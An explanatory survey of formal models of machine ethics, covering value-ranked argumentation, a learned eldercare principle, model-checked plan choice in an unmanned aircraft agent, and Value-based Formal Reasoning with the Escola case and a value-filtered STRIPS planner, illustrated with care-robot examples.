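Every value a route promotes gives the robot an argument for taking it, and every value it demotes gives an argument against. Arguments for different routes attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same route. As in Bench-Capon's model, an attack fails if the attacked argument rests on a more important value. Luo and colleagues rank safety first, good condition second and privacy last. The safety argument for the crosswalk route then defeats the objection about water, and the safety objection to crossing elsewhere defeats the privacy argument for doing so. The robot therefore takes the crosswalk, even though it gets wet.

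Luo and colleagues work out only that ranking. Their rules give the following results for the other five strict rankings of the three values.

| Ranking, most important first | Acceptable routes |
|---|---|
| Safety, condition, privacy | Crosswalk |
| Safety, privacy, condition | Crosswalk |
| Privacy, then the others in either order | Crosswalk or away from it |
| Condition, privacy, safety | Away from the crosswalk |
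| Condition, safety, privacy | None |

No route is acceptable under every ranking, so this case has no equivalent of Hal's duty to replace the insulin. Even when a robot has values and its actions are correctly labelled, its behaviour can remain almost entirely undetermined until someone ranks the values.

The garden route is never acceptable, even when arguments defeat both of the other routes, because it promotes no value and the robot therefore has no argument for it. A route that affected none of the three values would be unacceptable for the same reason. A designer who used these rules would probably want to count reaching the pharmacy as a reason in itself for taking a route.

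### A principle learned from ethicists' judgements

A designer can ask ethicists about particular cases and have a program work out a principle that fits their answers, instead of writing down a ranking of values. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot that uses such a principle to choose its actions. The paper builds on earlier work by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher.

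The robot has seven duties, such as minimising harm to the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. In each situation a decision tree gives every action a score for every duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction. One of the situations closely resembles the missed dose: it is time for the medicine, the robot has reminded the patient, and the patient has refused. The robot's battery is full. Two of the duties, which concern patients who do not interact or do not move, score 0 for every action here. The other five scores are these:

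| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that an overseer will hear of it | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Go to the position where it waits for tasks | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

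The principle compares two actions at a time by subtracting one action's scores from the other's. It has ten clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every difference, and an action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. Warning scores one point higher than notifying on autonomy and the same on every other duty, so it is preferable under a clause that requires an action to be no worse on any duty except readiness. Warning is also preferable to waiting for tasks, under a clause that requires an action to be at least one point better on harm. That clause allows the action to be up to two points worse on doing good and any amount worse on autonomy. The robot sorts all six actions this way, which gives the order in the table, and warns the patient.

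A program learns the clauses from cases in which ethicists agree about which of two actions is better. It starts with minimums so low that either action in a case would count as preferable to the other. It then raises selected minimums until every choice the ethicists favoured satisfies at least one clause and no choice they rejected satisfies any. The finished principle fits every training case and extends to cases the ethicists never saw. It is also more flexible than a fixed order of priority. Autonomy determines the choice between warning and notifying, but it cannot justify an action that would leave the patient at greater risk.

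The ethicists' influence extends beyond the cases. The project ethicist also developed the list of duties and provided the examples from which a program built the decision tree. If the tree had scored a warning −1 for harm instead of 1, the principle would no longer rank warning above waiting for tasks. The principle is also limited to what ethicists agree on, because the training cases include only those with a consensus among them. In a new case, two clauses can favour opposite actions, and Liao and colleagues say the robot then has no ethical justification for choosing one over the other.

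### Proving that an agent follows its ranking

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) takes an ethical ranking as given and proves that a BDI agent follows it. The work grew out of Ethan, a prototype for unmanned aircraft that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had described earlier in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. Ethan normally follows plans its programmers wrote in advance and assumed to be ethical. If it has no plan left for a goal, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner marks each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and Ethan picks the plan whose possible violations are least serious under a ranking of those concerns.

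Dennis's lecture slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, give the rule for comparing plans. The agent ignores any concerns that both plans violate and compares the most serious remaining violation in each. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If the violations are equally serious, the plan with more of them is worse.

In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. The concerns, from least to most serious, are damaging itself, hitting airport equipment, hitting people and hitting a manned aircraft. Turning left may damage the aircraft and the runway lights, while turning right may damage the aircraft and hit a member of staff. Going straight ahead risks hitting a manned aircraft that is crossing, which is the most serious concern. Both turns risk damage to the aircraft itself, so that concern cancels out, and the aircraft turns left because hitting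 lights is less serious than hitting a person.

Like other priority orderings, this one handles risk poorly. Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan may violate a concern, not how severely or how probably. A route with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person would therefore rank below one certain to wreck the aircraft and the lights.

The proofs use model checking, in which a program examines every path the agent's reasoning could take within a stated range of inputs. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) summarises the main property: if the agent chose a plan that violated a principle, all the other available plans were worse. Dennis describes three ways of varying the inputs. The team tried every combination of violated concerns, without specifying the plans any further. It also fixed the plans and varied which were available, to confirm that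 the aircraft landed on a road only when it had no field to land in. Finally, it varied whether the plans succeeded. Within those ranges, this is much stronger evidence than a set of test flights, because the checker covers every combination.

### Who supplies the ranking

In all of these models, the ranking that decides the agent's choice comes from outside the model. Haret and Wallner's agent needs a ranking of its comparisons, Bench-Capon's audience and the pharmacy robot need a ranking of values, and Ethan needs a ranking of concerns. Ethicists supply the eldercare robot's ranking one case at a time. A defender can fairly answer that every model needs a starting point and that an explicit ranking is a good one. An airport authority can read Ethan's four concerns in a minute and object to their order, which it could not do if the preference were hidden in thousands of lines of code.

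Making a ranking explicit does not guarantee that anyone will notice an error in it. The printed code for the brake-failure scenario lists the four ranks in reverse, with damage to the aircraft as 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft as 1. This is probably a misprint, because the aircraft in the scenario turns left. But an agent that applied the stated rule to the printed numbers would drive straight at the manned aircraft. It would also satisfy the property that the model checker tests, since all its other plans would rank as worse.

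Checking the ranking is a separate task, and there are fewer tools for it. Dennis notes that "stakeholders" can in theory approve the rules or utilities as a fair record of their values, but she lists who the stakeholders are among the open problems. She also suggests testing the agent in specific scenarios to see whether it makes the choice that people consider correct. Anderson and Anderson have proposed a similar "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes as comparing the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This can reveal that a principle generalises badly, but it cannot detect a bias shared by the ethicists who judge the machine and those who trained it.

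Newer work makes the ranking easier to change. *Formal Raising* (2026), which compares its approach with Dennis and colleagues' system, proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI system's development and resolving conflicts with a priority structure that users can configure. Each resolution comes with an explanation, which may help people notice a bad priority, but somebody must still set the priorities.

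Bench-Capon's result suggests that a designer could reduce the burden by running a model under every ranking of its values and asking people only about the cases in which the recommendation changes. The pharmacy robot's values have six strict rankings. Ten values would have 3,628,800, which a computer could still work through for a small problem. How much this helps depends on the case. The designer would have nothing to ask about compensation in Hal's case, but would still need to ask about the pharmacy robot's route because no route is recommended under every ranking.

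Running every ranking would also not reveal a mistake in the labels. Suppose Ethan's planner does not detect the member of staff and labels the right turn only with damage to the aircraft. The left turn also threatens the lights, so the right turn looks better under any ranking of the concerns. Ethan then turns towards the person, and the proof that it chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs" remains correct. The labels also depend on which properties of an action count as relevant, and Dietrich and List treat that choice as part of a moral theory.

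## Values as a filter on propositions

In Zurek and Wyner's *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict* (2022), an agent tests every available proposition against its values and builds its arguments from those that pass. Two people who value different features can therefore read the same camera reviews and justify different purchases, one because her camera is light and the other because hers takes sharp pictures. Bench-Capon's model uses values only later, to decide between finished arguments. Zurek and Wyner write that in their proposal "there is no direct comparison between elements and no ordering over them".

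They later named the approach Value-based Formal Reasoning (VFR). *On Legal Teleological Reasoning* (Wyner and Zurek, 2023) applies it to judges, and the 2024 paper with Stachura-Zurek applies it to planning.

### How the filter works

In VFR, the value profile and the ratings of propositions are both functions. Each returns a weight on a shared scale, such as 1 to 4, or the mark "?" where no weight applies:

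- AgentValueToWeight, the value profile, gives W(a, v), the importance of value v to agent a.
- AgentValuePropWeight gives r(a, v, p), agent a's rating of proposition p by value v.

The acceptable set, which the papers call propBaseClean, contains every proposition that the agent doesn't rate below its own weight for any value:

acceptable(a) = { p : for every value v, it is not the case that r(a, v, p) < W(a, v) }

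The weight in the profile therefore works as a required level. In Wyner and colleagues' coffee example, someone who gives taste a low weight drinks both good and bad coffee, while someone who gives it a high weight sends the bad coffee back.

"Not below" differs from "at least as high" only because of the "?" mark, which has no place in the order, so every comparison with it is false. If an agent rates a proposition "?" on privacy, the rating is not below the required level, and the proposition passes on privacy. A proposition also passes on any value marked "?" in the agent's profile, because the agent requires nothing on that value. A proposition that has no bearing on any value always passes.

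The filter excludes a proposition that fails on any one value, however well it does on the others. Wyner and colleagues call this definition strict and leave more lenient versions to other work. In the 2022 paper, propositions that go against a value can also have negative weights. An agent that requires only −2 on a value can still accept a proposition it rates −1 on that value.

Unlike a weighted sum, the filter does not require the designer to set an exchange rate between values. But the levels and the ratings must share a scale. A privacy level of 2 in the profile is useful only if the designer knows what a proposition must be like to be rated 2 for privacy.

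### Four propositions and a missed dose

Wyner and colleagues give an example with two values, P and Q, which could be privacy and law enforcement. The agent requires 2 on P and 1 on Q, and rates four propositions as follows.

| Proposition | Rating on Q (required: 1) | Rating on P (required: 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | Fails on P |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
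| p4 | 1 | 3 | Passes |

The acceptable set is p2, p3 and p4. The paper's prose mistakenly describes this agent as having high requirements on Q and lower ones on P. The table and the accompanying program both use 1 for Q and 2 for P. This error could mislead a reader, because an agent with the levels swapped would accept p1 and reject p4.

The care robot can apply the same test to its privacy and safety ratings, which are 2 and 2 for the reminder, 1 and 4 for the phone call, and 4 and 1 for the closed case. If the robot requires at least 2 on both values, the phone call fails on privacy and the closed case fails on safety. Only the reminder passes, so a designer who thinks it is the sensible compromise can use this test to select it, although no weighted sum could rank it first.

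| Required privacy | Required safety | Acceptable set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Reminder, phone call, closed case |
| 1 | 2 | Reminder, phone call |
| 1 | 3 or 4 | Phone call |
| 2 | 1 | Reminder, closed case |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | Closed case |
| 2 | 2 | Reminder |
| Any other combination | | Empty |

The last row covers eight of the 16 possible profiles.

If the designer forgets to rate the phone call for privacy and the program records "?", the call passes at levels 2 and 2, and would pass even if the robot required 4 on privacy. Wyner and colleagues use "?" for weights that are either indeterminate or not relevant, but a care robot needs to distinguish the two. The colour of the curtains has no bearing on privacy, while a disclosure that nobody has assessed may be the most serious one in the system. A safer design would use one mark for "not relevant", which passes, and another for "not yet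 assessed", which fails or is referred to a person.

### Importance and minimum in one number

Wyner and colleagues describe the weight in a value profile as a value's importance, but their definition uses it only to set a minimum. The two often differ. Someone may love good coffee and still drink bad coffee at a railway station, so taste is important to her but her minimum is low. A pharmacist may care far more about curing patients than about labelling, yet sell a cough syrup that rarely works and refuse to sell any mislabelled bottle.

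This causes trouble when a designer tries to adjust the robot. When the required levels of safety and privacy are both 2, the robot gives the reminder. Suppose the designer decides that safety matters more than privacy and raises the required safety level to 3. The reminder now fails on safety and the phone call still fails on privacy, so no option passes. She might have expected the robot to phone the family, since the phone call has the best safety rating. To get that result, she has to lower the required privacy level to 1, even if she doesn't believe privacy has become less important, because she has no other way to record her decision in the profile.

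The problem is hard to see in the coffee example because people who care about taste usually do demand better coffee. Wyner and colleagues could reply that caring more and demanding more go together often enough for a simple model. They could also drop the word "importance", because nothing in the definition depends on it. In their discussion, they describe the value profile as represented by a set of thresholds. On that reading, a high number means only that the agent is hard to satisfy.

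A designer who wants both ideas can store two numbers for each value, a minimum for the filter and a weight for importance. The weight would not affect which propositions pass. The robot would naturally use it to choose among several acceptable options, a step the 2024 paper leaves to future work. But that would require comparing options, which VFR was supposed to avoid.

### From acceptable propositions to arguments

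An acceptable set is a collection of statements, some of which may be incompatible. An agent can find both "the door is open" and "the door is shut" acceptable, because neither conflicts with its values. VFR adds rules of the form "if these propositions hold, then so does that one" to reason with such a set.

A subjective knowledge base is a set of propositions and rules from which only acceptable propositions follow. This condition is stronger than requiring each premise to be acceptable, because if two acceptable premises and a rule lead to an unacceptable conclusion, the agent can't keep all three. The definition doesn't determine which one the agent gives up, so two agents with identical values and ratings can have different knowledge bases.

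A subjective reasoning chain is an argument that an agent builds from its knowledge base. It consists of a conclusion and exactly the propositions and rules needed to derive it. The chain must not contain circular reasoning or incompatible propositions, although the knowledge base may.

### *Escola*: one verdict, two justifications

Wyner and Zurek's example is *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a California Supreme Court decision that they mistakenly attribute to the U.S. Supreme Court. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it deeply. A jury found for her, and the court upheld the verdict on appeal.

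Chief Justice Phil Gibson, joined by four colleagues, relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). This doctrine lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it, if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. The bottle had stood in the restaurant for at least 36 hours, so the company no longer controlled it when it exploded. Gibson held that control at the time of the alleged negligence was enough if nothing had damaged the bottle since. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted manufacturers to be liable for dangerous defects even when they had not been negligent. He argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while an injured person may face ruin.

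Wyner and Zurek begin with a simplified version that has two judges and two values, individual responsibility and the public good. Each judge rates three propositions.

| Proposition | Judge requiring responsibility 3, public good 1 | Judge requiring responsibility 2, public good 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers are better prepared to handle the costs of injury | Rates it 1 and 2: fails | Rates it 2 and 3: passes |
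| The company had control when the alleged negligence took place | Rates it 3 and 2: passes | Rates it 3 and 1: fails |
| The company should pay compensation | Rates it 3 and 2: passes | Rates it 3 and 3: passes |

Both judges can vote for compensation, but neither accepts the other's premise. The fuller version has three judges and two rules. Under the first rule, compensation is due because the company had control and no damage occurred after delivery. Under the second, it is due because the manufacturer is responsible for the quality of its goods and is better prepared for the costs. Two judges accept only the premises of the first rule, and the third, who represents Traynor, accepts only those of the second.

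Wyner and Zurek treat the two justifications as compatible because no proposition in one excludes a proposition in the other. In their earlier paper, two reasoning chains are subjectively incompatible if each contains a proposition outside the other agent's acceptable set, and this counts as a form of attack even when the propositions are logically consistent. By that definition, Gibson and Traynor attack each other's arguments. The later treatment fits the case better, since Traynor concurred in the judgment but wanted to replace its legal basis.

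The opinions don't show that either judge found the other's premises unacceptable. Traynor called it "needlessly circuitous" to rest liability on negligence, but he did not dispute Gibson's conclusions about the bottle. He also relied on one of them, "no damage after delivery." His opinion limits a manufacturer's liability to injuries that can be traced to the product as it reached the market, so his rule would not have helped Escola if someone had cracked the bottle in the restaurant. Yet Wyner and Zurek leave this premise out of his acceptable set.

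In VFR, an agent leaves a premise unused because he rejects it, but a judge may simply not need the premise. An alternative model would put all four premises in both acceptable sets and let each judge choose an argument. Zurek and Wyner acknowledge that their definition of a reasoning chain "says nothing about selection amongst the available alternatives". To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need evidence beyond the opinions, such as how a judge responds when a case depends on a premise he has previously ignored.

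### Hiding unwelcome facts

The *Escola* premises are of different kinds. A judge's values may reasonably lead her to accept or reject the principle that manufacturers should be responsible for the quality of their goods. But whether anything damaged the bottle after delivery depends on what happened in the restaurant, so she would be mistaken to accept only the answer that suited her values.

Psychologists call this kind of thinking motivated reasoning, and Zurek and Wyner set out to model it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the experimental literature and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it. For example, someone who wants to believe he will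 do well at university may remember more of his successes than of his failures.

In Kunda's account, this process has a limit that VFR lacks. People try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. When the arguments are strong, they may have to accept conclusions they dislike. They usually don't notice that they have searched their memory selectively, so they keep what Kunda, following earlier researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity". A VFR agent, by contrast, can exclude a proposition no matter how much evidence supports it. VFR does not specify whether acceptable propositions are true or even believed to be true.

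A VFR agent also differs from Kunda's directional reasoner, who has a preferred conclusion and would welcome any premise that supports it. The VFR agent tests each premise separately and may reject one that leads to a conclusion it accepts. In the two-judge version of *Escola*, the judge who requires 3 on the public good accepts compensation. The company's control of the bottle would support it, but he can't use that premise because he rates it only 1 on that value.

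Kunda reports that accuracy goals can reduce bias. In a simulated murder trial, Tetlock (1983) found that people who expected to justify their beliefs to others were less swayed by the order in which they received information. The effect appeared only when he told them this before they saw the evidence. Those he told afterwards had apparently already taken in the evidence in a biased way. The same could happen in a machine that filtered out some facts before reasoning carefully about the rest, because careful reasoning would not bring back the excluded facts.

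The evidence for motivated reasoning is open to dispute. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that people might draw self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions fitted their existing beliefs. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss three open questions about the phenomenon.

Wyner and Zurek say their model of judges is descriptive and do not claim that judges ought to reason this way. A description of bias can be useful. But the 2024 paper applies the same acceptable set to agents that someone might build, and describes it as "the belief set that the Agent uses for reasoning". A designer who took that literally would build the human bias into the machine.

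This could go badly with the care robot. Suppose it rates "the patient has missed a dose" 1 for safety, because a missed dose is dangerous. At a required safety level of 1, the robot can reason with this fact. At level 2 it can't, so it has no reason to give a reminder or phone anyone. Raising the required safety level therefore excludes more warnings. Irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the curtains, still get through because they are rated "?", which always passes.

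Filtering derived propositions makes this worse. Suppose the robot accepts "the patient refused the tablet" and has the rule that a patient who refuses a tablet has missed a dose. The conclusion that the patient missed a dose is unacceptable, so the robot must drop either the proposition or the rule. Dropping the rule would be particularly harmful, because the robot would then fail to recognise a missed dose whenever a patient refused a tablet.

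One rating can't record both how urgently the robot should attend to a fact and how good it would be for that fact to be true. A missed dose matters a great deal to safety, so a defender could say that the robot's ratings are wrong and that the designer should rate the statement 4. This would keep the warning, but Wyner and colleagues choose an agent's goals from the same acceptable set, so the robot could then properly try to bring about a missed dose.

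### Filtering goals but not beliefs

The simplest fix is to keep two sets of propositions. The first contains the agent's beliefs, which are added only on the basis of evidence. The second, the acceptable set, limits what the agent may aim for or knowingly bring about. The robot then acts because it believes that the patient has missed a dose and finds this unacceptable.

Wyner and colleagues partly do this in their planner, which filters the agent's goals and the effects of its actions but not the initial state. In one of their examples, the initial state contains an unacceptable proposition that one operator can delete. The agent couldn't plan to delete that proposition if it had no way to represent it. Their description of the acceptable set as a belief set therefore doesn't match their planner, and a designer should follow the planner.

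Predictions also count as beliefs. "If the robot phones the family, they will learn the medical details" is a factual claim about the phone call, even though it describes an effect the robot may not accept. If a privacy filter removed the prediction, the phone call would look harmless. The robot should keep the prediction and apply the filter to the effect.

With the repair, both judges in Wyner and Zurek's account of *Escola* would accept the same facts about the bottle and differ only over principles, such as whether a company should pay without having been negligent. The model could then no longer represent a judge who ignores facts, which was the purpose of the 2022 and 2023 papers. An engineer should therefore adopt the repair, but a researcher studying biased judges should keep the original version.

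Even an engineer may sometimes want values to restrict which facts an agent uses. A care robot may have a patient's diagnosis from the medical record but should not use it when helping a neighbour find a lost key. A rule that keeps the diagnosis out of that task is enough, and the robot can still store the diagnosis and treat it as true. Such a rule depends on what the robot is doing and who is present, while a VFR acceptable set is the same for every task.

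### Awareness without a preferred answer

Logics of awareness, developed since the 1980s, distinguish the facts an agent has from the facts it uses. In standard logics of knowledge, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which is impossible for any person or machine. Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed several remedies in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. In one of their logics, roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

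Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, sets out the version that Fagin and Halpern published in 1988. At each state, the model gives the set of states the agent considers possible and a separate list of the statements it is aware of. Three definitions follow:

- The agent implicitly knows p if p is true in every state it considers possible.
- The agent is aware of p if p is on its list.
- The agent explicitly knows p if it implicitly knows p and is aware of p.

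Schipper's running example is the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the price by $20, and the buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the possibility that the other is aware of. The buyer has no belief about whether there will be a lawsuit, because the question has never occurred to her.

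An awareness list resembles an acceptable set because both determine which statements an agent can reason with. Fagin and Halpern put so few restrictions on the list that a designer could fill it with exactly the propositions that pass a value filter. The agent would then explicitly know only what it knew implicitly and found acceptable. In the models Schipper concentrates on, whatever an agent knows implicitly is true, so limited awareness can keep the agent from explicitly knowing a truth but can't make it know a falsehood. An acceptable set doesn't exclude falsehoods in this way, because a false proposition can pass the value filter as easily as a true one.

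Lorini and Song (2022) compute an agent's awareness from its belief base, so the designer doesn't have to supply a separate list. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) still requires awareness for explicit knowledge, but being aware of something and implicitly knowing it is no longer enough.

Many awareness logics add a symmetry condition, under which an agent is aware of a proposition if and only if it is aware of its negation. In Schipper's example, anyone who can think that a certain mould has antibiotic properties can also think that it doesn't. VFR has no such condition. The care robot might rate "the patient has missed the dose" 1 for safety and "the patient has not missed the dose" 4. At a required level of 2, it could accept the reassuring proposition but not the alarming one. A symmetric filter would exclude both or neither, so it could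 stop the robot from considering whether the patient has missed the dose, but it couldn't bias the robot towards one answer.

Symmetry, which means excluding a proposition's negation along with the proposition, would not make it safe to filter the missed dose. A robot that never considered whether the patient had taken the medicine would be as useless as one that always assumed he had. But symmetry does help with information that the robot should keep private. Suppose the robot may not use the proposition "the patient has diabetes" when talking to visitors, but may use "the patient does not have diabetes", which seems harmless. If a visitor asks, the robot can tell her that a patient does not have diabetes, but must decline to answer about a patient who does. A visitor who notices the pattern can infer the diagnosis from the refusal. To keep it private, the designer has to exclude both propositions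 from those conversations.

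## Planning with only acceptable consequences

Wyner and colleagues use the acceptable set to restrict a STRIPS planner's goal and operators, and call the resulting planner STRIPS-VFR. Every proposition in the agent's goal must be acceptable, and no two may be incompatible. An operator is usable only if everything it adds is acceptable. Its preconditions and deletions are unrestricted, and so is the initial state.

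Suppose the care robot requires at least 2 on both privacy and safety, so only the spoken reminder passes. The designer can no longer make it aim for a record that shows a declined dose and a closed case. The robot also cannot phone the family with the medical details as a step towards some other goal, because that operator adds an unacceptable proposition.

The rule limits the possible goals but does not determine which one the robot adopts. Any consistent set of acceptable propositions can be the goal, including the empty set, which the robot achieves by doing nothing.

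### A worked example

Wyner and colleagues illustrate the planner with the same four propositions as before, of which p2, p3 and p4 are acceptable and p1 is not. They give the propositions no content, so suppose that they mean the following:

- p1: the floor is wet
- p2: the patient is in bed
- p3: the robot is at the bedside
- p4: the patient has the tablets

At the start, p1 and p2 are true, and the goal is p4. The agent has three operators, and Wyner and colleagues later add a fourth, O3′.

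| Operator | Requires | Adds | Deletes | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | p1, p2 | p3 | p1 | Mop the floor on the way to the bedside |
| O2 | p2 | p3 | Nothing | Go straight to the bedside |
| O3 | p3 | p4 | Nothing | Hand over the tablets |
| O3′ | p3 | p1, p4 | Nothing | Hand over the tablets and spill the water |

The robot must be at the bedside before it can hand anything over, so it has to begin with O1 or O2. If it begins with O1, the floor is no longer wet and the state becomes {p2, p3}. O3 then gives {p2, p3, p4}. If it begins with O2, inertia keeps the floor wet and the state becomes {p1, p2, p3}. O3 then gives {p1, p2, p3, p4}.

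STRIPS-VFR allows both plans, because O1, O2 and O3 add only acceptable propositions. Wyner and colleagues call the second result "subideal" but give the agent no rule for preferring the first, and they leave the choice between executable actions to future work. O3′ would create two more plans in ordinary STRIPS, but the agent can't use it in STRIPS-VFR because it adds p1.

Wyner and colleagues wrote a small program in Prolog, a logic programming language, to check their definitions. It computes the acceptable set from the agent's ratings and finds the two plans, and adding O3′ does not produce a third. This confirms that the definitions work on two toy examples, but it provides no evidence about speed or problems of realistic size. They describe the program only as experimental.

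The count of two also depends on a test that is in the program but not in the definitions. The program rejects any move that adds nothing new to the state. Without that test, the robot could go to the bedside (O2), then mop (O1), then hand over the tablets (O3), and finish with a dry floor. The test is probably there to stop the search from looping, but it also rules out steps that only clean up, so a robot running the printed code cannot mop the floor after going straight to the bedside, although the definitions permit it.

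### Unacceptable facts that were already true

To deal with unacceptable facts that remain, such as the wet floor, Wyner and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Any operator that requires an unacceptable proposition to be true as a precondition must also delete that proposition. O1 satisfies the rule because it requires a wet floor and dries it. They describe settings ranging from a "liberal" one that ignores unacceptable facts to a "totalitarian" one that removes them all.

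The stricter rule is still fairly liberal. O2 and O3 satisfy it automatically because they do not have the wet floor as a precondition, so the robot may still leave the floor wet. The rule would exclude a version of O1 that required a wet floor and did nothing about it, but a designer could make that version usable by removing that precondition, which would turn it into O2.

The rule can also block useful responses. The reminder operator requires "the patient has missed a dose", and speaking to the patient does not by itself undo that. If the robot finds the missed dose unacceptable, the rule excludes the reminder, along with any other first step towards fixing the problem. Operators that have nothing to do with the missed dose remain available.

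Ordinary STRIPS already has a simpler way to remove unacceptable facts, because a goal can list propositions that must be false in the final state. Wyner and colleagues interpret this list as what the agent does not "want", but they leave it empty in the example. If the list contained "the floor is wet", the robot could no longer achieve the goal by going straight to the bedside and handing over the tablets, but it still could if it mopped on the way. Putting every unacceptable proposition on the list would give the totalitarian setting. But then a single unacceptable fact that no operator can delete, such as a patient's broken hip, would leave the robot with no plan for any goal, even fetching a glass of water.

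### Good enough instead of best

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Many critics find this too demanding, and satisficing consequentialists reply that an act may be permissible if its consequences are good enough. Wyner and colleagues classify their planner's ethics as satisficing. They also call it pluralistic, because it uses several values that do not reduce to one; act-based, because it evaluates the consequences of single acts; and preferential, because each agent tries to satisfy its own values. They do not argue that this is the best moral theory, and they say they are not trying to build a machine that finds the morally best action.

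Other planners look for the best plan. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a language-model critic is instructed to check whether an agent's plan achieves the highest possible weighted total of value gains. A plan may lower one value for a while to gain more later. STRIPS-VFR has no total to maximise, so it does not reject an acceptable plan when a better one exists.

Satisficing can also reduce computation. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, point out that a planner looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan. Their planner accepts any plan that achieves the goal and violates no safety constraint, so it can stop at the first such plan it finds.

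The filter tests only what the agent adds to a state. It therefore doesn't ensure that states of affairs are morally good enough, although Wyner and colleagues say it does. In their own example, one of the permitted plans ends with a wet floor. The filter is closer to a rule against causing harm. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines such a rule for plans, under which a plan must not cause any of the bad facts in its final state. The robot that leaves the floor wet satisfies this rule because the floor was wet when it arrived.

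The two rules still differ over O3′. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) treats a plan as harmful, and so impermissible, if the agent could have prevented any bad fact in the final state by skipping some of the plan's actions. If the robot goes straight to the bedside and then spills the water, the plan passes this test because the floor would have been wet anyway, but STRIPS-VFR excludes it. If the robot first mops the floor and then spills the water, the floor ends up as wet as it was at the start, but the plan fails the test because the floor would have stayed dry without the spill.

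Judging each act separately also rules out plans that cause temporary harm. Suppose the robot must unlock the medicine cabinet to fetch a dose and will lock it again afterwards. If "the cabinet is unlocked" is unacceptable on safety grounds, the robot can't take the first step, whatever it plans to do later. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue for evaluating whole plans because an early loss may be necessary for a much larger gain.

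Weld and Etzioni allow for such cases with a constraint called "restore". The agent may break a condition while it works if it restores it before it finishes, as when a program uncompresses some files to search them and then compresses them again. Their planner first finds a way to achieve the goal and then adds cleanup steps. If it can't do both, the goal takes priority. This would let the robot fetch the dose, but the designer would have to decide whether it is safe for the cabinet to be open even briefly.

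The preferential part of the theory makes acceptability relative to each agent. A robot that requires only 1 on privacy may phone the family, and the model has no independent standard for judging this wrong. Wyner and colleagues suggest that two agents can cooperate if every proposition in their intermediate and final states is acceptable to both. This condition is stricter than the one for a single agent. Two identical robots could not cooperate on a plan that left the floor wet, although either could carry it out alone.

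### Four operators that pass the filter

Three further limits follow from the definitions, although Wyner and colleagues do not discuss them. This table illustrates them with invented operators. In these examples, the robot finds each added proposition acceptable.

| Operator | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the bedside table | The table is cluttered | The table is tidy | The table is cluttered; the call button is within reach |
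| Wait | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Give medicine A | The patient is awake | The patient has taken A | Nothing |
| Give medicine B | The patient is awake | The patient has taken B | Nothing |

### Destroying an acceptable fact

When the robot tidies the table, it also moves the call button out of reach, so the patient can no longer summon help. The robot may rate "the call button is within reach" 4 for safety, but the rating has no effect because the filter does not test the facts that an action deletes.

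A ban on deleting any acceptable proposition would prevent the robot from ever leaving the kitchen, because leaving deletes the harmless proposition "the robot is in the kitchen". The designer could instead add "the call button is out of reach" to the effects of tidying and rate that proposition. This works only if she remembers to do the same for every operator that might move the button. Testing the negation of everything an operator deletes would be more systematic, but it could double the number of ratings she has to supply.

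Weld and Etzioni's solution is to list the conditions that the agent must not break, using a constraint called "dont-disturb". In their example, a user asks a program to reduce disk use below 90%, and a constraint forbids deleting files that have no backup on tape. If the planner considers deleting such a file, it can look for a way to make this safe, such as backing up the file first. Otherwise it must find another way to free the space, or refuse the request. The care robot could likewise put the call button on the bed before tidying the table. A drawback of this method is that someone has to write the list. Checking an operator against a constraint is fast, but the extra steps can make the search for a safe plan much longer, and the planner may never find one.

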